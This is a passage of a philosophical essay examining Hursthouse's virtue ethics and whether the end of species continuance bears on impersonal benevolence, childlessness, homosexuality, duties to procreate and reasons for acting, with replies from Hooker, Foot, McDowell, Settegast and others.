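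Parental love has an even closer connection with the species end. A parent who gets up for the third time in a night does so because the baby is crying and it is her baby, without thinking about the species. Yet the species continues largely because enough people respond to reasons like hers. Some moral philosophers seem to ask us to outgrow this kind of attachment.

### Impersonal benevolence

Hursthouse uses the species end against only one proposed virtue, impersonal benevolence, a concern for the good of all that gives no extra weight to one's own children, friends or species. She associates it, a little cautiously, with the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer. She doubts that it serves the second and fourth ends, the continuance of the species and the good functioning of the social group.

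Hursthouse asks us to imagine rational animals who had trained themselves to "care naught for their own children or each other's company". Human children take many years to bring up, and adults do it largely because they love the children. It is hard to see why these animals would go on nurturing their young without that love, or why they would still live as social animals if they took no pleasure in company.

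Impersonal benevolence could also be difficult to pass on. Nobody is born with it, so each generation would have to teach it to the next, whereas wolves don't have to teach their pups to be wolves. Teaching it takes patience with particular children, which these parents might have trained themselves out of.

Hursthouse puts the burden of proof on those who recommend impersonal benevolence, without claiming to have refuted them. She asks them for "at least a speculation" about how an impersonally benevolent species could keep going. Her method partly justifies this. It revises ethical beliefs piece by piece while relying on the rest, as Neurath's sailors rebuild their ship at sea. Nearly everyone relies on love of their own children, so whoever wants to remove it should say what would replace it. But many people also rely on the belief that other people's children matter just as much as their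 own.

John Cottingham's *Partiality and the virtues* gives Hursthouse some support. Cottingham observes that many moral philosophers officially hold theories unconnected to the preferences for family and friends that run through their own lives. He thinks a theory is unstable if it recommends attitudes we couldn't honestly imagine building into daily life. This is good evidence that people would find impersonal benevolence very hard to acquire. But Hursthouse imagines a species that already has it, and Cottingham's point is weaker evidence about what would happen in that case.

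Her description of that species also seems unfair to defenders of impartiality. Someone who gives no *extra* weight to his own children can still care about them. If he cared about every child as much as most fathers care about their own, his own children might do well. He wouldn't divide his time equally among the world's two billion or so children, because each would get almost none. Children do best with a few adults who know them, so he has an impartial reason to want particular adults to look after particular children. A child's parents are usually the obvious choice, so his household might look much like anyone else's from outside.

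Hursthouse could answer that children need to matter to somebody in particular, and not only to get good care from whoever has been assigned to them. A father who would move to another family tomorrow if he could do more good there may not give his daughter what she needs, however kind he is to her today. If so, an impartialist should want parents to love their own children specially. An impartialist can consistently want this, but it concedes a good deal to Hursthouse. She is testing a trait, which includes what a person feels, and the impartialist now agrees that it is better for most people not to feel impersonally benevolent. The impartialist can still defend impartiality as a way of making certain decisions, such as where to send money.

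Some couples give a large part of their income to strangers on impartial grounds and raise happy children, which shows that a strong concern for strangers is compatible with being a good parent. But as far as anyone can tell, these parents love their own children far more than the strangers. They don't have the trait that Hursthouse is attacking, so their example doesn't settle whether she is right about it.

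The effects of a trait also depend on how many people have it. A few thoroughly impartial people might do a society a lot of good by running its hospitals or dividing up its food in a famine while their neighbours raised the children. But Hursthouse's argument is about a whole species of impartial animals. She doesn't consider worker bees defective, even though honeybees would soon die out if every bee were a worker.

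Hursthouse might reply that bees come in castes with different ways of living, whereas a virtue is supposed to make someone good simply as a human being, so we should be able to want everyone to have it. This requirement is reasonable, and it allows that impersonal benevolence may be admirable in a few people, like an unusual talent, without being a virtue that all humans should have.

Communal child-rearing is the most promising way to supply the speculation Hursthouse asked for. Suppose that the adults of a village bring up all its children together and love them equally. This seems possible, and wolf packs already do something a little like it. Such a village could serve all four ends, but the adults' love would still be partial, since they would love the village's children and not children elsewhere. The example therefore shows that a group can do without special love for one's biological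 children, but not that it can do without special love altogether.

The opponents' best reply may come from the fifth aspect. Wolves have to rely on affection, but human beings can act for reasons, and an impersonally benevolent person has reasons to bring up children, because the children need it and so will their children. Someone who counts the good of future people equally with her own might do more for the continuance of humanity than the woman who cares only about her grandchildren. We can't tell from the four ends whether principle would be as dependable as love when a child needs care at three in the morning, because that is a question about human psychology.

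How well Hursthouse's argument does depends on which version of the test she uses. Copp and Sobel understand her to be saying that impersonal benevolence seems unlikely to serve the ends as well as our current norms of benevolence do. That is plausible, at least for the thoroughgoing form of the trait. But if a virtue need only not be inimical to the ends, she has to show that impersonal benevolence would actually endanger the species or wreck its social life, and she has given a reason to worry about this without showing it. Since she asked only for a speculation, her opponents have probably supplied enough to meet the burden. (Copp and Sobel also build a dilemma on this case, about whether nature can set standards for us at all.)

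### Whether the ends protect strangers

Christopher Gowans argues that the four ends can't justify a much more ordinary kind of impartiality. Most people now accept moral universalism, the idea that every human being has moral worth and deserves serious consideration. Hursthouse's virtuous person behaves as if she accepts it too, and is charitable to strangers as well as friends. In his view, the four ends support charity towards the people one lives with and depends on, but give no reason to care about human beings as such.

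The species end does little to support concern for strangers, even though they are human too, because the species could continue without any particular stranger, or without most of the world's present population. If continuance were the only reason to care about people far away, we could stop caring once there were enough humans somewhere else.

The fourth end, the good functioning of the social group, offers a little more. According to Roy, Hursthouse mentions in passing that we can regard ourselves either as a collection of social groups or as a single global one. If the group includes everyone, its good functioning gives each person some reason to care about distant strangers. But biology doesn't require anyone to define the group that widely, and a person who does has probably already decided that strangers matter. Even a global group could function well while neglecting a few of its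 members, so this end would not guarantee that each of them has equal worth.

The weaker form of the test partly answers Gowans's objection. Charity towards all human beings isn't inimical to any of the four ends, so it can be a virtue. But charity limited to one's compatriots might also pass, in which case the test gives no reason to prefer the wider kind.

Settegast replies that Gowans misunderstands the four ends by treating them as a criterion for directly accepting or rejecting ethical beliefs. Hursthouse means them to guide ethical argument, not to replace it with a decision procedure. On this reading, she doesn't have to derive the equal worth of strangers from the ends. She can support it in other ways, such as with the thought that a stranger's pain hurts as much as a friend's, provided that the resulting trait doesn't work against the four ends.

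This is a fair account of her method, and it fits her statement to Hooker that the clause about the continuance of the human species does not specify a foundational value. But it means the ends settle less than Hursthouse sometimes suggests. If other ethical beliefs have to establish that strangers matter, then the ends can't by themselves show that a person who loves strangers as much as her own children has a defective character.

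## Whether people who have no children fall short

Hursthouse's four ends may protect strangers too weakly, but another objection is that one of them, the continuance of the species, counts against people who have done nothing wrong. If she judges human beings partly by this end, then nuns, gay couples and people who never wanted a family all seem to be worse human beings for having no children. Most people would reject the theory rather than accept that conclusion.

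### Hooker's objection

In *The Collapse of Virtue Ethics*, Brad Hooker objects to what Hursthouse's test seems to imply about homosexuality. His argument is roughly as follows. A virtue must serve the four ends, or at least not work against them. People attracted only to their own sex are less likely to have children, so homosexuality seems to work against the continuance of the species. Hursthouse would then have to call it a vice. Since it plainly isn't one, something must be wrong with her test.

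Hooker considers Hursthouse's theory the most interesting version of virtue ethics, and he wants to revise it toward rule-consequentialism, which chooses rules by their results. He thinks that people who accept a rule not only obey it but also come to think and react in certain ways. Someone who accepts the rule against lying in this way more or less has the virtue of honesty. Hooker can therefore keep much of what Hursthouse says about character while changing the standard for which traits are good.

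Hooker's standard is the good of everyone, counted impartially. He would also drop characteristic enjoyment from Hursthouse's list, because some characteristic human enjoyments are obviously bad. Hursthouse says that only enjoyments we can rightly endorse count, but Hooker objects that this removes nearly all the descriptive content from the word "characteristic". If we ask only which traits do the most good overall, the problem about homosexuality seems to go away, because gay relationships improve the lives of the people in them and don't harm anyone else.

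This revision wouldn't require parents to be impersonally benevolent. Hooker distinguishes between assessing dispositions impartially and concluding that impartial benevolence should be everyone's chief disposition, which he says no true rule-consequentialist could accept. He also thinks that Judith Jarvis Thomson, a well-known opponent of consequentialism, ended up with a rule-consequentialist view without acknowledging it, because she suggested choosing dispositions for their general consequences and then judging acts by those dispositions. Hursthouse's test also looks at what traits usually bring about, so she is plausibly close to the same view.

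The revision may be a problem for people who think virtue matters in itself. In *Hooker on Rule-Consequentialism and Virtue*, Miller (2013) discusses a proposal from one of Hooker's books that the virtues have intrinsic value and are also part of accepting the best rules. Miller is not certain that Hooker endorses the proposal, but argues that if he did, Hooker's theory would no longer properly be consequentialist.

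Rule-consequentialists also have to explain why people may remain childless, since the results would be terrible if everyone accepted a rule against having children. They can reply that the best rule is probably something like "have children if you want them and can look after them", which works as long as enough people want them. But Hursthouse can give much the same reply, so Hooker's objection gives her a reason to change theories only if her test does condemn homosexuality.

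### Traits and practices

Hursthouse answered Hooker in the same 2002 issue of the journal *Utilitas*. She argued that homosexuality is not a character trait, so her test cannot show that it is a virtue or a vice.

Hursthouse evaluates emotions and desires as well as actions, and sexual orientation is largely a matter of desire, so a critic could say that gay desire is defective even if it isn't a whole character trait. But if all we know about a man is that he is attracted to men, we don't know whether he is generous or mean, or what he would regard as a good reason for doing anything. Homosexuality has no characteristic reasons of the kind justice has, such as "I promised her." Hursthouse also restricts ethical evaluation to what reason and choice can in principle shape, as Settegast explains, and people don't seem able to reason themselves into a different orientation.

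Even if homosexuality were a trait, it would not be a vice just because it failed to be a virtue. A fondness for stamps, for example, is neither. Humans would have a problem if everybody were exclusively gay, but nobody is proposing that everyone should be. A minority of gay people does not threaten the species, and many gay people have children.

A critic might then turn from the desire to what people do about it, such as having gay sex or living without children. Hursthouse calls these practices, and she judges practices by the virtues or vices they express. Her dispute with Hooker about vegetarianism shows how this works. Hooker thinks the moral reason not to eat meat is mainly the welfare of animals, and he doubts that a theory built on human ends can adequately account for that. He also can't see how the theory could count vegetarianism as a virtue when people enjoy eating meat. Hursthouse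 doesn't need vegetarianism to be a virtue if compassion requires it. A compassionate person refuses meat because the animal suffers, which is the kind of reason Hooker was looking for. *On Virtue Ethics 10*, a reader's notes on the book, describes another argument, based on temperance, that eating meat is greedy and self-indulgent for most people.

Suppose one woman has no children because she runs a hospice and knows she could not give a child enough of her time. Her neighbour has none because he resents anyone having a claim on him, and he neglects his sick father for the same reason. Neither adds to the next generation, but only the neighbour has a bad character. His character would still be bad if he had four children, and he might do more harm. People can also have children for poor reasons, such as to save a failing marriage.

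Some philosophers object to gay sex because they think sex has a natural purpose. Edward Feser defends the perverted faculty argument, which holds that it is wrong to use a bodily power in a way that frustrates its natural end. *Natural Goodness, Sex, and the Perverted Faculty Argument* (2021) uses Geach and Foot's ideas to argue that Feser overlooks how far natural goodness depends on the species. The paper concludes that at least some kinds of sex that can't lead to conception contribute to human flourishing. This is plausible, because sex plays a part in human companionship that it doesn't play for snails. Hursthouse has her own reason to agree, since she judges by all four ends together, and sex can give pleasure and strengthen a couple's attachment even when it can't produce a child.

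Hursthouse also denies that her clause about the continuance of the species states a foundational value. If it did, we might judge every practice solely by its effect on continuance, and a gay couple would have to show that their relationship helped the species. She can instead assess a practice using all the ethical beliefs she has good reason to hold, including beliefs about love and what people owe one another.

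Hursthouse's general method may make things too easy for her, because she could appeal to her other beliefs whenever the species end gave an unwelcome answer. This worry has less force here, because the claim that homosexuality isn't a character trait doesn't depend on any prior approval of gay relationships.

### Whose survival and whose enjoyment

The exchange with Hooker also cleared up an ambiguity in the list of ends. "Individual survival" could mean the survival of the person who has the trait, or the survival of individuals generally. Hursthouse meant the first, and she meant that person's enjoyment too. In the notes to her reply, she says she reread her book and was embarrassed to find the misunderstanding "all-too-understandable". She introduces the ends on page 199 but does not separate these two from the other two until page 248.

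The distinction affects how close Hursthouse is to rule-consequentialism. If all four ends concerned people in general, her test would pick out the traits that are good for everyone, and her view would be close to Hooker's. But she also considers whether honesty is good for the honest person. Other people's survival and enjoyment still matter, but they count through the functioning of the group.

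Hursthouse's distinction between individual survival and the continuance of the species also matters for people without children. If I die, I have not survived, however well everyone else is doing, but the species can continue even if I have no descendants. A childless teacher can be patient with children, enjoy their company and gladly pay taxes for their schools, and these dispositions help one generation to follow another. The distinction doesn't determine how much any particular person has to contribute, though, so a critic could still claim that everyone owes the species a child.

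### Foot on infertility

In *Natural Goodness*, Foot says that "[l]ack of capacity to reproduce is a defect in a human being," which sounds harsher than anything in Hursthouse's reply. But Foot thinks that choosing to be childless or celibate need not be defective. She holds that human good includes more than the good of plants and animals does, so a person may have reason to give up family life, for instance because of the work she has to do.

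Woodcock (2006), in *Philippa Foot's Virtue Ethics Has an Achilles' Heel*, finds the remark about infertility offensive, and thinks Foot should have warned readers earlier that she wasn't yet making a moral judgement. He points out that infertility is a heavy psychological burden for many people, and more often for women. Foot locates vice in the will, so an infertile woman has a natural defect only in the sense that a short-sighted one does, and neither is a worse person for it. A woman of seventy doesn't have even that defect, because losing fertility with age is part of how human beings live.

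In ordinary speech, calling something defective usually, but not always, suggests that somebody ought to fix it. Hlobil and Nieswandt note in *Foot without Achilles' Heel* that someone can coherently say that all the land mines in a field are defective and that this is how they should be. Likewise, a man who never wanted children may be glad to learn that he is infertile, and nothing in Foot's account implies that he should seek treatment.

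The MIT Press Reader's *Why Choosing to Have Children Is an Ethical Issue* quotes Hursthouse as saying that "to be unable to have children is a lack, a privation, a misfortune". This is true of people who long for a child, and a misfortune is not a fault. But the article takes her to imply that having children is the default, so that people need a justification only for not having them. It argues for the reverse, because a decision to have a child brings a new and vulnerable human being into the world. This seems right, at least in ordinary circumstances. Treating the continuance of the species as an end doesn't support a presumption against childless people if enough other people are having children, and a virtuous person would think carefully before having a child who will depend on her completely for years.

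Woodcock's main criticism of Foot is that she must either take her standard from natural facts about humans and accept objectionable conclusions, or avoid those conclusions by relying on an ethical standard that doesn't come from nature. Childlessness is a good example. A healthy wolf that never tried to mate when it had the chance might well be defective, but Foot excuses a healthy man who stays celibate for the sake of his work. She can do this only because she thinks his work can give him a good reason, and we don't learn that from studying how often humans reproduce.

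Jessy Jordan accepts that Foot does not ground her standard in what is empirically typical of humans, but denies that this is a fatal weakness. Hursthouse can give the same defense even more easily, because she never claimed to work from neutral facts. But then neither of them can show from biology alone that celibate people are blameless. They also need the belief that some things are worth giving up a family for.

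### How many people can go without children

A population can stay the same size even if childlessness is widespread. Suppose that, with low child mortality, this requires an average of 2.1 births per woman, and that a fifth of women have no children. The other four fifths must then average 2.1 divided by 0.8, or about 2.6, which they could do if some had two children and somewhat more had three.

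If the mothers averaged only 2.1 children, the average for all women would be about 1.7, and each generation would be roughly four fifths the size of the one before. A population of eight billion would still number more than 800 million after ten generations. If nothing changed, on this simple arithmetic it would die out after about a hundred generations, or some three thousand years. People would have plenty of time to notice and to make it easier to raise children.

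The example of two sisters counts against treating the continuance of the species as a quota of births. If every woman owed the species 2.1 children, the replacement rate, a woman with none would fall 2.1 short, and her sister with five would more than make up the shortfall. But having no children is not in itself a defect in the first woman's character, and her sister's extra children don't improve it. When Hursthouse judges people by the continuance of the species, she judges traits such as affection for children, which a person can have whether or not she is a mother. What those traits require her to do depends on her circumstances, including how many other people are having children.

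### A remnant of fifty people

Hursthouse notes that Hooker agrees with her that there could sometimes be a duty to procreate. Suppose that a plague leaves only fifty people alive, including twelve men and twelve women who are young enough to have children. Even at the old replacement figure of 2.1 children per woman, they would need about 25 births to produce a generation as large as their own. If three of the women had none, the other nine would have to average 2.8. They would probably need more than that, because more children would die without hospitals. One woman's decision would noticeably affect the size of the next generation, which it does not do in a population of eight billion.

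Hursthouse holds that an action is right if it is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. Copp and Sobel point out that sometimes there is no one thing a virtuous person *would* do, only several she *might* do. Having children is normally like this, because some virtuous people have them and others don't. To say that the fifty have a duty to procreate is to say that a virtuous person in their position would try to have a child unless she had a strong reason not to.

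It is harder to say which virtue would motivate her. Justice is doubtful if the duty is supposed to be owed to the future children, because people who don't exist have no claim on anyone to create them. Parental love comes too late, since there must first be a child to love. Courage might help a woman face childbirth without a doctor, but it wouldn't give her a reason to think the risk was worth taking.

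Benevolence towards people who already exist gives a better answer. The youngest survivors might be small children, and if nobody else is born, they will grow old with no one to look after them and the last will die alone. An adult who cared about these children would have a serious reason to want younger companions for them. Fairness might add to this reason if everyone was relying on a next generation and somebody left all the work of producing it to the others. But a person can do her part by growing food or teaching, so fairness alone doesn't show that any particular woman must become pregnant.

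Benevolence can also weigh against having children. If the camp is starving, a kind person may refuse to bring a baby into it. A woman who nearly died in her last labour has a good reason not to risk another. Infertile people can't have a duty to do the impossible. A gay man might have the same duty as the other men, and he could father a child without pretending to love a woman.

Even if a woman had a duty to procreate, the other survivors wouldn't be entitled to enforce it. If a man has the only kidney that could save his cousin, refusing to donate it may be selfish, but surgeons must not take it by force. Pregnancy demands far more of a person's body than most duties do, and the woman's consent matters at least as much as the man's. The other survivors may tell her what they hope for and promise to help. If they threatened to withhold her food until she agreed, they would be treating her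 body as common property. A community that forced women to bear children might last longer, but the people who ran it would be unjust. Justice also requires the men to take on more of the other work, since they can't share the pregnancies.

The case is hardest when all fifty are adults and none of them wants children. They have thought about growing old without younger people to help them, and they accept it. No child will be left behind, and nobody is taking advantage of anyone else. The benevolence and fairness they owe one another no longer seem to give them a duty to have children. If Hursthouse still thought they ought to, she would have to say which virtue they lacked, or claim that the continuance of the species is itself a reason to have children.

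## From a standard for judging traits to a reason for acting

We can judge a thing by a standard without having any reason to help it meet that standard. So even if having traits that serve the continuance of the species is part of being a good human being, it doesn't follow that everyone has a reason to promote that end, though this would be the simplest thing for Hursthouse to say. Brown (2005), in *Really Naturalizing Virtue*, gives the example of an oak that would be a better oak if it had more water, which doesn't imply that anyone ought to water it. Brown thinks the same is true of people. If a coward would be a better human being with more courage, nothing follows directly about what he or anybody else should do.

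Foot also kept the two matters apart. In *Conversations on Ethics* (Voorhoeve 2009), she said that over her career she had made slow progress on two questions, the nature of moral judgement and the rationality of acting morally. A philosopher could explain what it means to call someone a good human being without showing that anyone has a reason to be one.

Suppose a seed bank asks a retired refrigeration engineer to spend the winter repairing its cooling plant. The bank stores seeds so that people could farm again after a catastrophe. The engineer would rather stay home. Whether Hursthouse's theory gives him a reason to go depends on the role the four ends play in the theory.

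### Three readings of the four ends

Some readers take the four ends to be goals that each person has reason to pursue. Brown reads Hursthouse as holding that a rational person must take effective steps towards her ends and must also have the right ends, which are the natural ones. Copp and Sobel likewise read her as holding that people morally ought to be especially concerned with the continuance of human beings. If these readers are right, the engineer has a reason to go as soon as he learns that the seed bank would help humanity survive. Other reasons might outweigh it, but he is reasoning badly if he gives it no weight.

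Brown thinks this makes the theory too rigid. A woman who gave up having children for a life of prayer would be irrational, and also immoral, since on this view the two words mean nearly the same. He would rather call people rational if they take effective steps towards whatever ends they have, and use the natural ends as a separate measure of what is in their interest. He also rearranges Hursthouse's list so that enjoyment and the good functioning of the group serve two ultimate ends, survival and reproductive success. Natural selection would explain why people value these ends. Brown adds that this doesn't show reproductive success to be good, so the engineer could understand evolution and still ask why he should leave the house.

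On another reading, the four ends serve only as a test for which traits are virtues, and the virtues supply the reasons for acting. To persuade the engineer, the seed bank would have to mention something a kind, just or grateful person would care about, such as the people who would starve without the seeds. Kindness may be a virtue partly because kind people help the species continue, but on this reading that fact doesn't itself give the engineer a reason to act.

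Hlobil and Nieswandt give the clearest account of how this can work, though they are writing about Foot. If a friend helped me get a job, that is a reason to thank her. Foot explains why it is a reason by describing what human beings need in order to live well together. I can be justified in thanking my friend without knowing this explanation, just as a student can draw a valid inference without being able to prove that it is valid. The explanation also doesn't have to be one of my reasons. If every explanation of why something is a reason had to become a further reason, it would need an explanation too, and nobody could ever finish deliberating.

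Hlobil and Nieswandt argue that we can't freely swap one description of a reason for another, even when the two necessarily go together. The fact that H₂O is water is a conclusive reason to believe that the water in my glass is H₂O, but the fact that water is water is no reason to believe this, although water is necessarily H₂O. This is their reply to a critic who might say that if I know my friend's help is a reason *because* humans do well by acting on such things, I can act on that knowledge, and human flourishing becomes one of my reasons. On their view, even if gratitude is a virtue partly because it helps the species continue, it doesn't follow that I have a reason to thank my friend for the sake of the species.

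Settegast offers a third reading, on which the four ends are conditions for ethical reasoning to make sense. He compares them to what Ludwig Wittgenstein called hinges, the things people must hold fast in order to doubt or argue about anything else. According to Settegast, acting for good reasons by its nature serves the four ends, even though the people who act well are not aiming at them. Similarly, people keep a language alive by asking each other the time, and hardly any of them do it to save the language. On this reading, the engineer gets no extra reason to go to the seed bank. If he acts for good reasons, wherever he spends the winter, he is already acting in a way that belongs to a life serving the four ends.

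Hursthouse's text best supports the test reading. She applies the four ends to traits, and the species doesn't figure in the virtues' characteristic reasons. In her reply to Hooker, she also allows that a trait may pass if it is merely not inimical to the ends. That would be a strange thing to say about goals, because a person who only avoids hindering a goal isn't pursuing it. Settegast also reports that Hursthouse repeatedly insists that the ends don't provide "motivating reasons" and don't have to.

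The best evidence for the goals reading is that Hursthouse objects to impersonal benevolence by asking how a species that had it could keep going. But she is asking how the trait would affect the animals that had it. She doesn't tell parents to love their children for the sake of the species, and parents who did would probably love them less well.

Settegast agrees that nobody has to aim at the four ends, so much of the evidence for the test reading also supports his, as does Hursthouse's description of her project as Wittgensteinian. But his reading also implies that ethical reasoning would make no sense without the species end, and this evidence isn't enough to show that. If the last two people alive, both too old to have children, were sharing out the last of the water, they could still argue about what would be fair, and one of them could still cheat. Settegast might answer that they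 learned what fairness is in a world with generations in it. That is true, but it explains how they got the idea and doesn't show that the idea has stopped making sense. His strongest support is Hursthouse's reply to Williams that anyone who deliberates already assumes that living well is possible. One can grant this and still doubt that living well has to include the continuance of humanity.

### Copp and Sobel's dilemma

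Even if the four ends serve only as a test of character traits, they need some authority over the people being judged. Copp and Sobel argue that Hursthouse can't give the ends that authority without contradicting herself.

Hursthouse holds that nature determines how a wolf should be, but she says that the idea of nature being normative for humans "is one we will no longer accept". Suppose she is right that impersonal benevolence would fail to foster the four ends. If it follows that we have no good moral reason to adopt it, then the ends natural to social animals determine how human beings should be, and Hursthouse has accepted that nature is normative for humans after all. If it doesn't follow, impersonal benevolence might be a virtue despite failing the test, and the four ends no longer settle what a virtue is.

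Copp and Sobel add that Hursthouse arrived at the list by generalising about creatures whose nature does determine how they should be. Since she says that human nature does not determine how humans should be, she needs a new argument for applying the same list to them, and Copp and Sobel can't find one.

Hursthouse's best reply is that natural facts can help support an ethical judgment without settling it alone. She writes of a "mixture of constraints imposed by nature and the ethical outlook". The natural fact that human children need many years of care and the ethical belief that neglecting them is terrible together count heavily against a trait that would leave children without anyone who loved them, though neither would do so alone. Similarly, the fact that the tide comes in at six doesn't by itself determine what anyone should do, but it matters to an adult looking after children on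 a sandbank.

If this is what Hursthouse means, she avoids the contradiction. On this reading, her denial that nature is normative for us means that the way humans have mostly lived doesn't settle how they ought to live. Natural facts can still count against a trait, as long as some ethical belief makes those facts matter. But then each end has only as much authority as people's other ethical beliefs give it. This makes little difference to her argument about pain, early death or the collapse of a community, because almost everyone already thinks these are bad. Beliefs about the distant future of humanity are much less settled. The woman who cares about her grandchildren but not about people in ten thousand years may accept all the same natural facts as Hursthouse and share most of her ethical outlook.

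Moral Apologetics reports a similar dilemma from John Hare. Human beings feed and defend themselves partly by deceiving and coercing one another. Hare argues that Hursthouse must either use ethical principles to screen out such behaviour before she draws conclusions from human nature, or count any typical trait that leads to the four ends as a virtue. He accepts that the four ends limit which ideals a person can sensibly hold, but denies that they oblige anyone to do anything. In his view, obligation comes from God's commands. One can accept his point about limits without the theology, and it fits the weaker form of Hursthouse's test, in which the species end works as a veto.

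Settegast would say that Copp and Sobel are wrong to treat the four ends as requirements imposed on reason from outside by nature. He thinks the ends belong to the form of human practical reason itself, so nobody has to explain how a biological fact could give us a reason to act. This would remove the contradiction, but it depends on the claim that ethical reasoning requires all four ends. The example of the two survivors and their water makes that claim doubtful for the continuance of the species.

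Julia Annas suggested another way to understand the authority of the ends. According to Settegast, she takes Hursthouse to regard them as a kind of biological barrier. On this reading, human nature is the material practical reason has to work with, and some of it can't be changed. A town planner who forgot that people need sleep would plan badly, whatever her ideals. Settegast objects that such a barrier only stops people from carrying out certain plans and doesn't make any of their reasons better or worse.

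The species end raises a further difficulty because people can cross this barrier. A generation could decide to have no children, and its members might still live out their lives in reasonable comfort, whereas nobody can decide to live without sleep. If the four ends had authority only where human nature could not be overridden, the continuance of the species would have less authority than almost anything else on the list.

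Annas also raises her own objection, which Allodi (2019) sets out in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the analogy between moral judgments and the evaluation of other living beings*. She thinks Hursthouse lets reason decide how people serve the four ends but not whether they should, and that this gives biology too much power. Reproduction is part of the human life cycle, and it burdens women more than men. Someone might infer that women ought to let it limit their lives, and that a woman who refuses is defective. Annas is sure this conclusion is wrong, but she questions whether Hursthouse's theory gives anyone grounds to reject it.

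It does on the test reading. We cannot rightly see good reason to have the trait of accepting a narrower life because one is a woman, and justice counts against a society that demands it. But this answer again relies on ethical beliefs that Hursthouse did not get from the four ends. Annas would rather treat biological facts only as part of the material that reason has to work with, and in practice the two philosophers may not disagree much.

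### The wolf that asks why

McDowell had raised the same problem in *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995) by imagining a wolf that acquires reason. Until now it has hunted with the pack because that is how wolves live. Now it can think of alternatives, such as hanging back during the chase and taking its share of the meat afterwards, and it can ask why it shouldn't.

Telling the wolf that wolves need to hunt together won't persuade it to join the hunt, because it already knows this and may eat well while the others do the hunting. In a passage that Hlobil and Nieswandt quote, McDowell concludes that once reason appears, the nature of the species "abdicates from a previously unquestionable authority" over the individual. Human beings may need the virtues as wolves need cooperation, but McDowell says, in a passage Allodi quotes, that this need "does not cut any ice" with a person who doubts that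 reason requires virtue.

McDowell thought, as Hursthouse does, that people with a decent upbringing can see that there is reason to be just without needing biology to confirm it. He therefore wasn't recommending idleness, and his wolf example is a more serious problem for a philosopher who hopes to prove the value of virtue from outside ethics than it is for Hursthouse.

Foot is the more obvious target. Clewell (2011), in *The Promise and Limits of Natural Normativity in a Neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics*, explains that she regards acting morally as part of practical rationality. If I know that I depend on other people, it would be irrational not to take them into account. But the idle wolf does take the other wolves into account, since it counts on them to catch the elk. Mutual dependence gives it a reason to keep the pack going and to avoid getting caught shirking, but that doesn't amount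 to a reason to do its share.

Foot also replies that if justice is part of practical rationality, someone who admits this and still asks why he should be just is asking for a reason to act rationally. She says he is looking for a reason "where reasons must a priori have come to an end". This seems right about anyone who admits that much, but the wolf might not. It could be asking whether the needs of the pack are a reason for *it* at all.

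Hlobil and Nieswandt distinguish two things the wolf might want. It might want a further reason to hunt, beyond the others' need for its help. If it always demanded a further reason, no answer could satisfy it. Or it might want grounds for believing that the others' need is a reason to hunt. A philosopher can offer such grounds by describing the life of wolves, much as a logician can explain why a rule of inference is good. The explanation doesn't have to be something the wolf could have worked out by pure reason before it joined the hunt.

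Hlobil and Nieswandt also discuss Foot's comparison with duelling. Under the rules of duelling, your opponent's shot may be a reason to fire back, but you can reject duelling altogether. McDowell's readers might think that a rational animal can reject the rules of its species in the same way. Hlobil and Nieswandt think the comparison is misleading, because duelling is one of many practices, all of which we assess by the standard of practical reasoning. They concede that a critic who believes reason can find some other standard within itself will not accept this, and they call the result a stalemate.

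Micah Lott's *Why Be a Good Human Being?* (2014) takes up the challenge, which Lott states as explaining why human nature, a product of evolution, should have rational authority over us. He replies, roughly, that the question wrongly separates human nature from reason. McDowell adds reason to an animal that already has a complete way of life without it, but human beings never had such a life. Reasoning about what to do is part of how humans live, so a standard for doing it well does not come from a nature alien to reason.

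Lott also thinks that we know about this way of life largely by living it. Moosavi's *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism* explains that, for Lott and Thompson, each of us has an idea of the human life form that doesn't come from observing specimens, because each of us bears that form. A person who has learned to be fair knows something about how human beings live well that a zoologist studying us from outside might miss.

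This is a good answer to the charge that human nature is foreign to reason. It also explains why McDowell's story seems more convincing about wolves than about us. But we can't infer which conclusions are well reasoned from the fact that reason is part of human nature. The woman who doesn't mind whether there are people in ten thousand years is using a human capacity when she thinks about it. Lott could say that she uses it badly, but to show this he would have to find something she has overlooked, not just repeat that she is human.

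The wolf's question about the hunt can be answered by pointing out that the others are hungry and did the running. A decent wolf would find that sufficient. But if the wolf asked why there should still be wolves in ten thousand years, the hunger of the wolves now in the pack would not be a reason.

### Why care about being a good human being

Gary Watson asked in *On the Primacy of Character* why a person should especially care about being a good human being, even if we grant that a good human being acts in certain ways. A gangster might accept that he is a bad human being and mind no more than he would mind being told he is a bad dancer.

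According to Copp and Sobel, Foot replied partly by rejecting the assumption that a reason must appeal to something the person already wants. She then treated Watson's question as one about whether people have reason to be moral. Copp and Sobel think she missed another way of asking it. A decent person with no wish to escape morality could still want to know why its demands should depend on which species she belongs to.

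Hlobil and Nieswandt's more surprising reply is that nothing in Foot's theory implies that anyone should care about being a good human being. Foot cares whether we have reason to aim at the things a good human being aims at, such as "good rather than harm to others, or keeping faith". The gangster should stop threatening the shopkeeper because the shopkeeper is frightened and the money belongs to him, and the gangster need not consider whether he himself is a good human being.

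Hursthouse's answer is similar. Settegast points out that people follow the reasons of virtue every day, and that on Hursthouse's view they are more certain of those reasons than of any philosophical argument for them. In her reply to Hooker, she approvingly quotes Watson's description of virtue ethics as "a set of abstract theses about how certain concepts are best fitted together", and she never meant such theses to motivate a gangster.

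The answer works well for honesty and kindness, because nearly everyone has some grasp of why it matters that another person is frightened. It helps less with the species end. If the engineer says he doesn't see why humanity should continue, Hursthouse can point him to a reason he already accepts only if there is one.

Hlobil and Nieswandt also discuss a criticism by Amy Lara, who observes that someone could understand perfectly why human beings need the virtues and still not feel moved to acquire them. She thinks virtue ethicists must fill this gap with either a moral requirement to be a good human being or the claim that it is good that flourishing human beings exist. The second would directly give the engineer a reason to act, since the seed bank would help such people to exist. But Hlobil and Nieswandt argue that Foot needs neither addition. Hursthouse doesn't need them either, and if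 she adopted the second, she would be using "good" in the way that Geach rejected.

The goals reading has no better answer to someone who doesn't care. Internet Infidels' *Neo-Aristotelian Ethical Naturalism* (2026) treats moral norms as advice to people who already have certain aims, as in "If you want people to thrive, then support education." The essay admits that there isn't much to say to Dostoevsky's Underground Man, who rejects happiness, including his own, out of spite. Advice about continuance would likewise not apply to a person who doesn't want humanity to continue, even if he felt no spite and was a good neighbour.

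### What a virtuous person would say to the seed bank

On the test reading, then, the engineer should look for his reasons among the virtues. Several ordinary virtues give him reason to favour humanity's survival, though some extend further into the future than others.

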